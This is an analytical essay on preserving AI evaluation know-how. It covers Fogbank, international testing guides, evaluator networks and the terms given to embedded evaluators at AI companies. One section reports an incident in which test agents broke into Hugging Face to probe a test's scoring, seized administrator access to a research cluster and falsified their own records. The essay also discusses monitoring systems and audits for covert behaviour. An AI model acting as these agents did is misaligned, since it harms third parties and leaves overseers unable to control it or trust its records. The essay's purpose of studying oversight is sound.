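Evaluators still have the scores, logs and reports for models that companies have withdrawn. These files are useful only if others can understand them after the people who wrote them have left. The American government learned how inadequate records can be when it tried to restart production of a nuclear warhead material it had last made in the 1980s.

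### Fogbank

The material's code name is Fogbank, and its composition is secret. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, was preparing to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed a new supply. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left. The old production line was gone too, except for a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

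NNSA ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process. In the meantime it would experiment in the pilot plant and look into a substitute material. The plan was sensible, but little of it happened on time. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when the agency moved the money to other warheads, and only partly resumed. NNSA had dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. The agency's own review of an earlier warhead programme lists "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong.

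In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead still slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay. Some sources give a total of $92 million, which includes the substitute twice.

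Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the failures in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The product's quality depended on an impurity that the original process had left in the material. The modern process removed more of that impurity and so gave a worse result. Nobody had documented the impurity's role, and apparently nobody had known about it.

Even if NNSA had kept every document and interviewed every retiring worker, it would therefore have learned a great deal, but probably not why the process worked. A plant that had never closed would have kept making good Fogbank without anyone knowing why. However, the original scientists had noted production failures similar to the new team's, so a fuller record of the failures in the 1980s might have shortened the search.

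### Know-how that stays in people

In 1995, five years before NNSA needed its Fogbank records, MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* argued that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. Their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can, so documents alone can't pass it on.

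MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of how nuclear weapons spread and on the recollections of people who had designed them. In a summary for The Independent, they recounted that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing than to copying.

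Scientists at the weapons laboratories had the same worry. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that they were writing down what they knew for an archive, the Knowledge Preservation Project, because they feared that the country might be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. The Fogbank batches failed twelve years later. An archive like this can preserve the large amount that experts know and can explain, but it will miss anything a process depends on that they never noticed.

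Arms-control groups drew a different lesson from Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the auditors had found terrible mismanagement rather than missing expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded from the Los Alamos article that restarting production had only needed some emphasis. Both groups had a stake, since supporters of new warheads were citing Fogbank as a reason to build them. But the audit supports their view of the delay. As GAO pointed out, the new plant opened a year late and the programme finished its first warhead a year late, so NNSA might well have met its deadline if the plant had opened on time.

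NNSA had allowed two years for relearning the process. The plant opened in about the spring of 2006, and the agency later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Relearning therefore took about as long as planned, despite a national emergency effort in the second year. Mismanagement explains why NNSA missed its date, but even good management could not have removed the need for relearning, which existed only because the knowledge had been lost.

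Fogbank is also awkward evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument because it concerns manufacturing more than design, and because people without the original staff eventually succeeded. They also had tools that the first makers lacked. In 2000, computer models could not show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, but by 2007 they had improved enough for NNSA to consider one seriously. Better tools sometimes make it unnecessary for newcomers to recover an old skill. The word "qualified" in the 1995 argument therefore matters, because losing tacit knowledge seems to delay the work by years rather than make it impossible.

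### The evaluator's filing cabinet

AI evaluation is much better documented than Fogbank was. Evaluators publish test code and methods, companies publish safety frameworks that set out which model abilities call for which safeguards, and long public reports now follow incidents. If every experienced evaluator left, their successors would still have extensive documentation.

| Document | What a newcomer gets from it | What she still has to judge |
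|---|---|---|
| Test code | The tasks, the tools and the scoring rule | Whether a failure came from the model or from broken software |
| Published methods | The settings and the number of attempts | Whether better instructions would have raised the score |
| Company safety framework | The promises and the thresholds | Which internal record would show that the company kept them |
| Incident report | What happened and in what order | Whether an odd transcript is the start of something similar |

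Some of what the right-hand column lists is now being written down. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES 2026). The guide covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. An evaluator who does this badly may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

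The network recommends dividing a test's questions into three groups. The evaluator tries about two to five to see how the model behaves, uses 70–80% to tune her instructions and settings, and keeps the last 20–30% unseen for the score she reports. Otherwise she may end up with instructions that suit those particular questions and a score that overstates the model's ability.

Applying this rule takes judgement. Suppose a test has 100 questions and she keeps 25 for the final score. If the model gets about half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. That may be too wide to compare two models. She could reserve more questions and tune on fewer, but she might then elicit less of the model's ability. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters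 more. An experienced evaluator would already know that, but a beginner might apply the percentages even when they leave too few questions for the final score.

An unrecorded detail, like the impurity in Fogbank, can change the results of an AI evaluation. The same model may have materially different abilities when run by two providers, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing power. Its answers can also vary with how a provider groups requests, even at the setting that should make them most predictable. The network therefore tells evaluators to record the provider, the model version, the exact code, all the settings and the full logs.

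But evaluators can record only what they suspect might matter. For the rest, the guide recommends trying a few questions first, comparing the results with published scores and investigating any large gap. METR did something similar when it ran the same models on both its old software and Inspect. NNSA could not do this because it had no working production line to compare with its new one.

### Same tests, different answers

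The network's joint exercises offer some evidence of how well a written method works when others use it. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from Britain. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the network was then called, reported that members documented their work so that they could compare approaches, and debugged the code together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, in which members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

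The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest up to then and the first to test agents, AI systems that plan and use tools to complete a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports what the teams shared. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which involved about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools. France and Kenya contributed new ones, and members translated the material so the tests covered nine languages. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two existing cybersecurity test sets with the same baseline settings. Each team then changed something different, and colleagues from other institutes read the transcripts.

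The clearest disagreements were over marking. Two AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and human markers checked their verdicts. The markers disagreed with one model in about 23% of cases and with the other in about 28%. In most languages, the models rated the agents as safer than the markers did because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

At a disagreement rate of 25%, the AI judge and a person would differ on about 250 of 1,000 transcripts. Having a person check 100 of them would reveal the rate, but not which of the other 900 the AI judge got wrong. Reading all 1,000 at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, a month's work for one person who already knows what to look for. The AI judge's instructions were written knowledge too, and the teams concluded that such instructions need repeated testing and revision before anyone relies on them.

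In the cybersecurity tests, one model's accuracy fell when the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other's hardly changed. Using a single fixed setting would have been unfair to one of them. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Suppose a model solves 50 tasks out of 100, and faults interfered with 40% of its failures. Its true score could be anywhere from 50 to 70. The upper end is unlikely because a model could still solve the faulty tasks another way, but only someone who read the transcripts would know about this uncertainty.

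The exercise is limited evidence about tacit knowledge because it involved few models, all now well behind the frontier, and did not compare experienced evaluators with beginners who had the same instructions. It does show that specialist institutes still had to do a lot of reading and arguing after they shared tasks, code and settings. The network had already concluded from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

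### No rules for the person inside

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that no standards yet existed for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, according to CNBC (2026). Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within an AI company with access to some of its staff, systems and records. Anthropic nonetheless announced in the same post that it would bring in people from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards.

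The network's guide was two months old by then, but it covers ready-made tests that software can mark. It leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret the results, how to test agents or safeguards, and how to measure whether a model is inclined to misbehave. These tasks are much of what a company would want an embedded evaluator to do. The guide was a reasonable place to start, because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and the network planned to turn to agents next.

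UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also collects members' writing on individual questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their purpose and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. The French institute advises evaluators who are short of time to begin with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. This is good advice for an embedded evaluator, who could spend a year reading internal records without finding anything that matters. But she can't follow the Canadian advice on her own authority, because many of the documents she sees will belong to the company.

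That September, California's governor signed two laws on independent verification organizations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One law sets up a framework for these organizations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The White House accord of the same month is only one page long. A registry can help a company find an evaluator, but the evaluator still has to know which logs to ask for when she starts work there.

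The agreements that evaluators signed with Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn are closer to what was missing, because each has to settle what the evaluators may see and what they may publish. A contract binds only its parties, but its terms could feed into a common standard, as the joint exercises fed into the July guide. The network ran its first exercise in November 2024, and members reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026). The guide came out seven months later. The process took twenty months for the easiest kind of evaluation. If models' time horizons doubled every four months, they would have doubled five times in that period. At the same pace, a shared guide for embedded evaluators would arrive in the spring of 2028, though it may come sooner because companies and governments now badly want one.

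### Advice that outlasts its numbers

The July 2025 exercise shows how written knowledge can go out of date. The cybersecurity teams gave each attempt a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Doubling the budget produced almost no extra successes. Anyone who reused that budget to test later models could have badly underestimated them. By July 2026, NAAIMES was referring readers to British research that found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger budgets.

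The advice that came with the figure has lasted better, because evaluators can still apply it to models released next year. The teams warned that more capable models might make use of a larger budget. They told testers to try several budgets on a comparable model, then set the limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping.

Most evaluation documents also mix material that dates quickly with material that lasts. Particular settings, lists of known cheating tricks and the tasks themselves date quickly, and so do company frameworks when a company rewrites its commitments. The reasons behind a method stay useful much longer, as does the rule against tuning and reporting on the same questions. Full logs also stay useful if the settings are saved with them, because a later reader may find something that the original evaluators had no reason to look for. Notes on failed attempts are worth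 keeping for the same reason, though people tend to throw them away first. All of this costs very little to store, so the main risk is that nobody saves it or remembers where it is.

Teaching people to use a document takes much more time than sending it to them, and that time grows with each new person. Anyone can send the network's guide to a hundred new evaluators in an afternoon. But suppose each of them then needs to spend 40 hours going through transcripts with an experienced colleague before she can work alone. Training all hundred would take 4,000 hours, or two and a half years of one expert's working time.

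Evaluators could reduce the time colleagues spend training newcomers by keeping old transcripts together with experts' verdicts and reasons. A newcomer could mark fifty transcripts on her own, compare her answers with the experts', and take only the disagreements to a colleague. If she differed on a quarter of them, they would have about a dozen to discuss instead of fifty. The human markers in the July 2025 exercise produced something close to the material needed. Somebody would have to keep adding transcripts from new models so that newcomers didn't learn to spot only the mistakes models made in 2025.

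## Professional networks: the investigation of the Hugging Face breach

When an AI company has a serious accident, its managers need to know whom to call, whether those people are competent, and whether it is safe to show them confidential records. Guides and contracts cover little of this. People mostly learn it by working together or by asking someone they already trust, and these relationships make up a professional network.

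OpenAI had to draw on its network at short notice in July 2026, after AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face. A little over five weeks after the company worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, three outsiders published a 91-page report on how the agents behaved.

### From the breach to the report

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
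| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 0 |
| 29 July | Outside investigators agree terms and start work | 9 |
| 5–6 August | Second visit to OpenAI | 16 |
| 15–16 August | Third visit | 26 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports | 37 |

The two companies were on good terms, but their contacts made little difference in the first week because apparently neither knew that the other was involved, so neither had a reason to call. Hugging Face had cut the attackers off by 13 July and announced the breach three days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, reports that OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. After an internal investigation, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials,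 and they realised that OpenAI had caused the breach when they learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face's chief executive soon thanked OpenAI for working with his company "on this and other topics".

OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first public statement that the security company CrowdStrike had been helping to check its account of the break-in since the early days of the response. OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research to look at the models' behaviour. Investigating break-ins is an established trade with many firms, but far fewer people have experience of reading an AI agent's records to work out why it misbehaved.

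### Three people for six days

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) documents the terms of the work unusually well. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under a contract with METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work in its offices at 6:30 that evening. The plan was to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total (18 person-days). They did much of the writing elsewhere.

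METR took no payment, as usual, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The team used roughly $400,000 worth, or about $22,000 per person-day on site, because it had about 1,300 transcripts to analyze. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and how it reasoned, and many ran to millions of tokens. Three people could not have read them all in the time available, so AI agents did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in part.

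The agreement listed seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour (OpenAI asked for this one)

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what the company planned to do about it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* pointed out that it also left out the following week, even though agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July.

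### From 30% of the record to nearly all of it

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. It had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators couldn't tell how much they were missing. To find out, they took a random sample of the messages that agents had sent one another and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writer of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

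OpenAI then assembled a much larger set, using a simple search that the investigators could inspect, and invited them back to study it. They traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in the set. Given the sample size, the true share could be slightly under 95%, but the earlier set had covered less than a third of the activity. On this third visit, the investigators also learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. If OpenAI had stopped at two visits, the report would have relied on the smaller set and would probably have missed the falsified records.

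The investigators couldn't run their own tests on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. Their AI assistants made errors that nobody caught for some time. The assistants were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered their records after 13 July.

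The investigators still corrected a widespread belief when they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked. Many people had believed what OpenAI said on 21 July, that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. The investigators had asked an AI system to sort 100 agents by main motive, and it put about 60 in the scoring group and about 30 in a group looking for solutions or for other agents' work. They had no time to check the sorting carefully, and the two motives often overlapped, so the order of the two is more reliable than the percentages.

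### Ties on record and ties guessed at

In July, OpenAI could call on METR, a group with relevant experience that it had known for years through METR's founder and METR's earlier tests of OpenAI's models. METR was already studying agents that exceed their instructions. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts known incidents by how far the agent overreached and how much it tried to conceal. METR's staff had also tried using AI agents as analysts and knew roughly how unreliable they were.

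The investigators' own organizations also have documented links with one another, including Greenblatt's contract and shared software. METR, Redwood and several AI companies all use Docent, Transluce's program for analysing agents' behaviour, according to Transluce's funding appeal, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*. Before joining METR, Cotra led the technical AI safety programme at what is now Coefficient Giving, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* notes. Someone in that job sees proposals from much of the field and presumably learns who does good work.

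Shared offices, conferences and old friendships may have helped produce the report, but that is an inference. OpenAI announced that it was working with METR and Redwood without explaining why it had chosen them, and it might have picked them on public reputation alone.

The speed of this access suggests that trust already existed. Within nine days of its finding, OpenAI had outsiders in its offices reading its agents' raw reasoning, which it considers so sensitive that it allowed only thirty excerpts into the published report. Few companies would do that for strangers. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure that month, which could also explain the access. A better test would be an equally embarrassing accident at a company that had no history with any evaluator.

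### The AI Evaluator Forum

Personal ties are fragile because they depend on individuals. If the only engineer who trusts an evaluator changes jobs, the evaluator may have no one to call. The AI Evaluator Forum is an attempt to make such ties more permanent. Its founders describe it as a collaborative network of independent organizations that evaluate AI in the public interest.

The Forum launched publicly in San Diego sometime between June 2025 and May 2026. The invitation, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, and from METR, SecureBio, the RAND Corporation, the University of Illinois and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The list shows which organizations were close to the project, though they may not all have been members.

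Several of these people had worked for the institutions they now hope to check. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to be OpenAI's policy chief. When The Decoder published *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, and its donors included employees of leading AI companies. Conrad Stosz, who appeared at the launch, had been acting director of the American government's testing center, and by September 2026 he was head of governance at Transluce. He presumably kept his government contacts, which helped Transluce but may have hurt the center.

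At the launch, the Forum promised a new standard for independent evaluations. The standard, AEF-1, sets out terms on which outsiders should do the work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, names three early adopters: Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three had speakers at the launch, so their adoption is weak evidence of whether the standard will spread to companies or to evaluators who weren't involved.

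Agreed terms could still save time during an incident, because a company and an evaluator that had already accepted a standard wouldn't have to argue about redactions. Evaluators organized later than AI companies and governments did. The big AI companies had set up the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2023, and it announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Governments formed their network of institutes in 2024.

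### Nine in ten bankers' bridges

The best-known measurements of how fast professional ties disappear come from banking. In *Decay Functions* (2000) and *Bridge Decay* (2002), the sociologist Ronald Burt followed several hundred bankers at one large financial organization over four years in the 1990s. Each year, staff named the colleagues with whom they had done substantial business, so Burt could see which relationships lasted from one year to the next.

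He was particularly interested in bridges, which are ties between two people who have no other contacts in common. A bridge gives each person information that their usual circle doesn't have. About nine in ten of the bridges were gone within a year. Ties lasted longer when the two people had colleagues in common, and older ties were more likely to survive.

At a 90% annual loss, the stock equation from the first section reduces 100 bridges to 10 after one year and 1 after two. Keeping 100 would take 90 new ones every year. On these figures, bridges decay faster than any other part of capacity discussed so far, except at the highest estimate for the Liberty shipyards.

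But Burt's figure probably overstates how fast an evaluator's useful contacts disappear. He counted a tie as gone when a banker no longer named the colleague in annual reports of business done together, which can happen simply because a deal has ended. The two may still answer each other's calls for years, which is what matters in an emergency. His bankers also worked for one employer, while the ties relevant here run between organizations and are sometimes backed by a signed agreement.

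AI companies reorganize often and their staff move between them, so an evaluator's contact may be happy to talk but no longer have access to the records the evaluator needs. A survey of friendships would still count that tie, even though it would be useless in an investigation. Working ties between evaluators and companies probably need renewing at least every year or two, through joint work if possible, but this is a guess because no one has measured how quickly such ties decay in this field.

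### Introductions and cliques

Professional networks can grow through existing contacts, because each person who trusts you can introduce you to others. Greenblatt got access to OpenAI's transcripts through METR's agreement. He and his colleagues then spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, any of whom may now be willing to talk to them again. Their visits may also have made it easier to arrange the autumn test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, though nobody has shown this.

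The gain from an introduction depends on whether the new contact knows different people. Suppose three evaluators each have ten useful contacts at AI companies. Each evaluator can reach thirty people by asking her two colleagues if none of the contacts overlap, but nobody new if all three know the same ten. The group with shared contacts will still work together more smoothly, since everyone knows everyone's habits and a person who leaks a secret will soon find that no one will speak to her. Dense networks like this one are therefore good at enforcing trust, which is a serious argument for them when the work involves confidential records.

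The first drawback of professional networks is that they exclude people. A company in a hurry calls whoever its staff already know, and those people gain the experience that gets them called again. A capable team in Nairobi or Seoul may never get its first investigation. Calling a familiar team can be both favouritism, as newcomers see it, and sensible caution, as insiders see it.

A second drawback is that people who talk mostly to each other tend to overlook the same things. The Hugging Face investigation had a similar problem with its tools, because the investigators relied on OpenAI's model to read the records of OpenAI's models. They noticed that its summaries were often written from the point of view of the agent in the records and understated deception. If every investigator uses the same assistant, a second report would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

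Close relationships also affect what people are willing to write. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they considered whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and it is a reason to want investigators who don't depend on companies inviting them back.

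Dense networks can also fail all at once. The study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 published reports on new models and found that the companies did 68% of them in-house. Among the remaining 166 or so, the same few outside evaluators recur across companies, with money from a small set of funders. If one large funder changed its priorities, several evaluators could shrink in the same year. Accidents at three companies in the same week would also strain the evaluators, because the companies would probably call the same few people.

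Burt's results suggest that a field will become denser if nobody intervenes, because ties within a group outlast ties to outsiders. Someone therefore has to be responsible for maintaining some of those outside ties. An evaluator could, for instance, put one person from outside the usual circle on each investigation, such as an accident investigator from aviation or a researcher from another country. This would slow the team down at first, for the reasons Brooks gave, so it is better to start with a small exercise than during a crisis.

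### What a directory could save

Events and directories should help people find each other, but the Hugging Face report could have come out at most nine days sooner with their help, because only nine days passed between OpenAI's finding and the start of the investigation. The actual saving would have been smaller, since OpenAI needed some of those days to understand what had happened and decide what to share.

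The investigation took the other 28 days. The team was on site for six of them and spent much of the rest preparing data, writing, and going through several rounds of comments and redactions. For example, the investigators submitted their second full draft on 7 August and waited five days for OpenAI's response, which came with the invitation to see the larger set of transcripts. Agreeing in advance which records a company will keep, and how quickly it will hand them over, would probably have saved more time than another conference.

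A smaller company that has never dealt with an evaluator might lose weeks where OpenAI lost days. California's planned registry of AI auditors could help such a company by providing names. It would be less useful for judging competence, unless it recorded each auditor's past work and how clients and critics rated it.

In one encouraging example of speed, the Forum published its September letter, with more than 100 signatories, six days after Anthropic's chief executive promised to embed outside evaluators. The organizers evidently had a good contact list. But signing a letter takes minutes, while an investigator has to clear her schedule, sign a confidentiality agreement and perhaps spend a month on the work. Evaluators could test how quickly they can start an investigation with a drill, in which a company reports an invented incident on a Friday evening and measures how long it takes for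 three qualified people to begin reading transcripts.

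## Institutional trust: letting outside evaluators into the companies

Three qualified people can be free on a Friday evening and still have nothing to read, because the transcripts belong to the company. Whether it hands them over is a matter of trust, which an outside evaluation needs in three places:

- The company must trust the evaluator with its secrets.
- The company's staff must trust that they may speak to her.
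- The public must trust what she reports.

A step that strengthens one of these can weaken another. If a company can cut whatever it likes from a report, it will show the evaluator more, but readers will believe the report less. An evaluator who used to work at the company knows which records to ask for, but her friendships there could bias her. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese laboratories could review one another's models. The public could be fairly sure that a rival wouldn't want to flatter the company it reviewed, but few companies would show a rival enough for a useful review.

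### From a pledge to signed terms

Dario Amodei made his pledge of 12 September in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman made a matching promise of "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed the idea but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organizations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The pledges left open who would pay, what the evaluators would see and what they could publish.

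The White House accord of 29 September did little to answer those questions. It encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as CNBC reported. A company could satisfy that clause by choosing its own auditor on almost any terms, so the accord fell well short of what Altman had promised. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it said that they supported its commitments under the accord. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on his blog, thezvi, that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

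The hardest bargaining was over publication. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The publicity may have helped, though most of the terms must have been settled before that week.

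Anthropic took 33 days after its pledge to reach an agreement with METR, and OpenAI took 65 to sign with its four evaluators.

### What each evaluator got

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. The first two rows of the table describe the lower tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the third.

| Evaluator | Team size | Duration | Access | Payment | Right to publish | Grounds for redaction |
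|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | | | Narrow investigations | | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can refuse approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | | | More information than the first tier | | No approval needed | Evaluator can challenge redactions in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | 6 | | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | None; METR uses its own funds | No approval needed | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and legal advice |
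| Anthropic, Accenture's Faculty | | Investment planned over 5 years | More limited than METR's | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's | |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | 6 | 4 months | Agreed claims, models and periods | | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | | | Model internals during training | | Yes, after redaction | Confidential information |
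| OpenAI, METR | | | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | None | Yes, after redaction | Confidential information |
| OpenAI, Transluce | | | OpenAI's own alignment tests | | Yes, after redaction | Confidential information |

METR's six researchers at Anthropic have company laptops and desks, and can look into things that nobody listed in advance. The company still keeps some material from them, including its models' architecture, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the team from showing a puzzling result to most of the people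 at METR who might understand it.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover the system that monitors OpenAI's agents.

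Apollo has the narrower task of examining four claims: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Four months is a reasonable period for this. Six people would spend about 500 person-days over that time, compared with the 18 that the Hugging Face investigators spent at OpenAI. But an evaluator who tests only the agreed claims may lack the time or permission to pursue an unexpected problem.

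Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire has said it will also publish findings. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI's interest in owning the company makes it poorly suited to reassuring the public.

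Anthropic compares its scheme to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government and banks can't pick different ones, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can presumably decline to invite them again.

### The November redactions

METR's 5 November report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic relied mostly on material the public can't see. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They studied internal data, interviewed about 15 key employees on topics fixed in advance, and submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

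Under the terms METR had agreed to, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text, includes the warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

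This assessment was separate from the October agreement, in which Anthropic had accepted much narrower grounds for redaction. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that the work had begun well before the embedded scheme. The broad right to redact therefore applied throughout, even though METR finished the assessment two weeks after Anthropic announced the new terms. Readers can't use the redactions to judge whether Anthropic has broken its October promise or will keep it.

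McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said they were made because the details were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is strong, since a report that helped competitors speed up would increase the danger METR was measuring. But both reasons probably apply to many of the same passages, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for profit.

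The evaluators' open letter of 18 September would not have settled this either. It allows companies to redact material to protect critical interests in intellectual property and public safety, roughly McCandlish's two reasons, but somebody still has to decide which interests are critical. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report. A second evaluator could also read the full report under the same secrecy rules and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. Readers would then have two opinions instead of one, and Anthropic would have to trust only a few more people.

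METR had worked under quite different terms earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The two researchers from METR and Redwood who tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer worked under tighter terms. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and published only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

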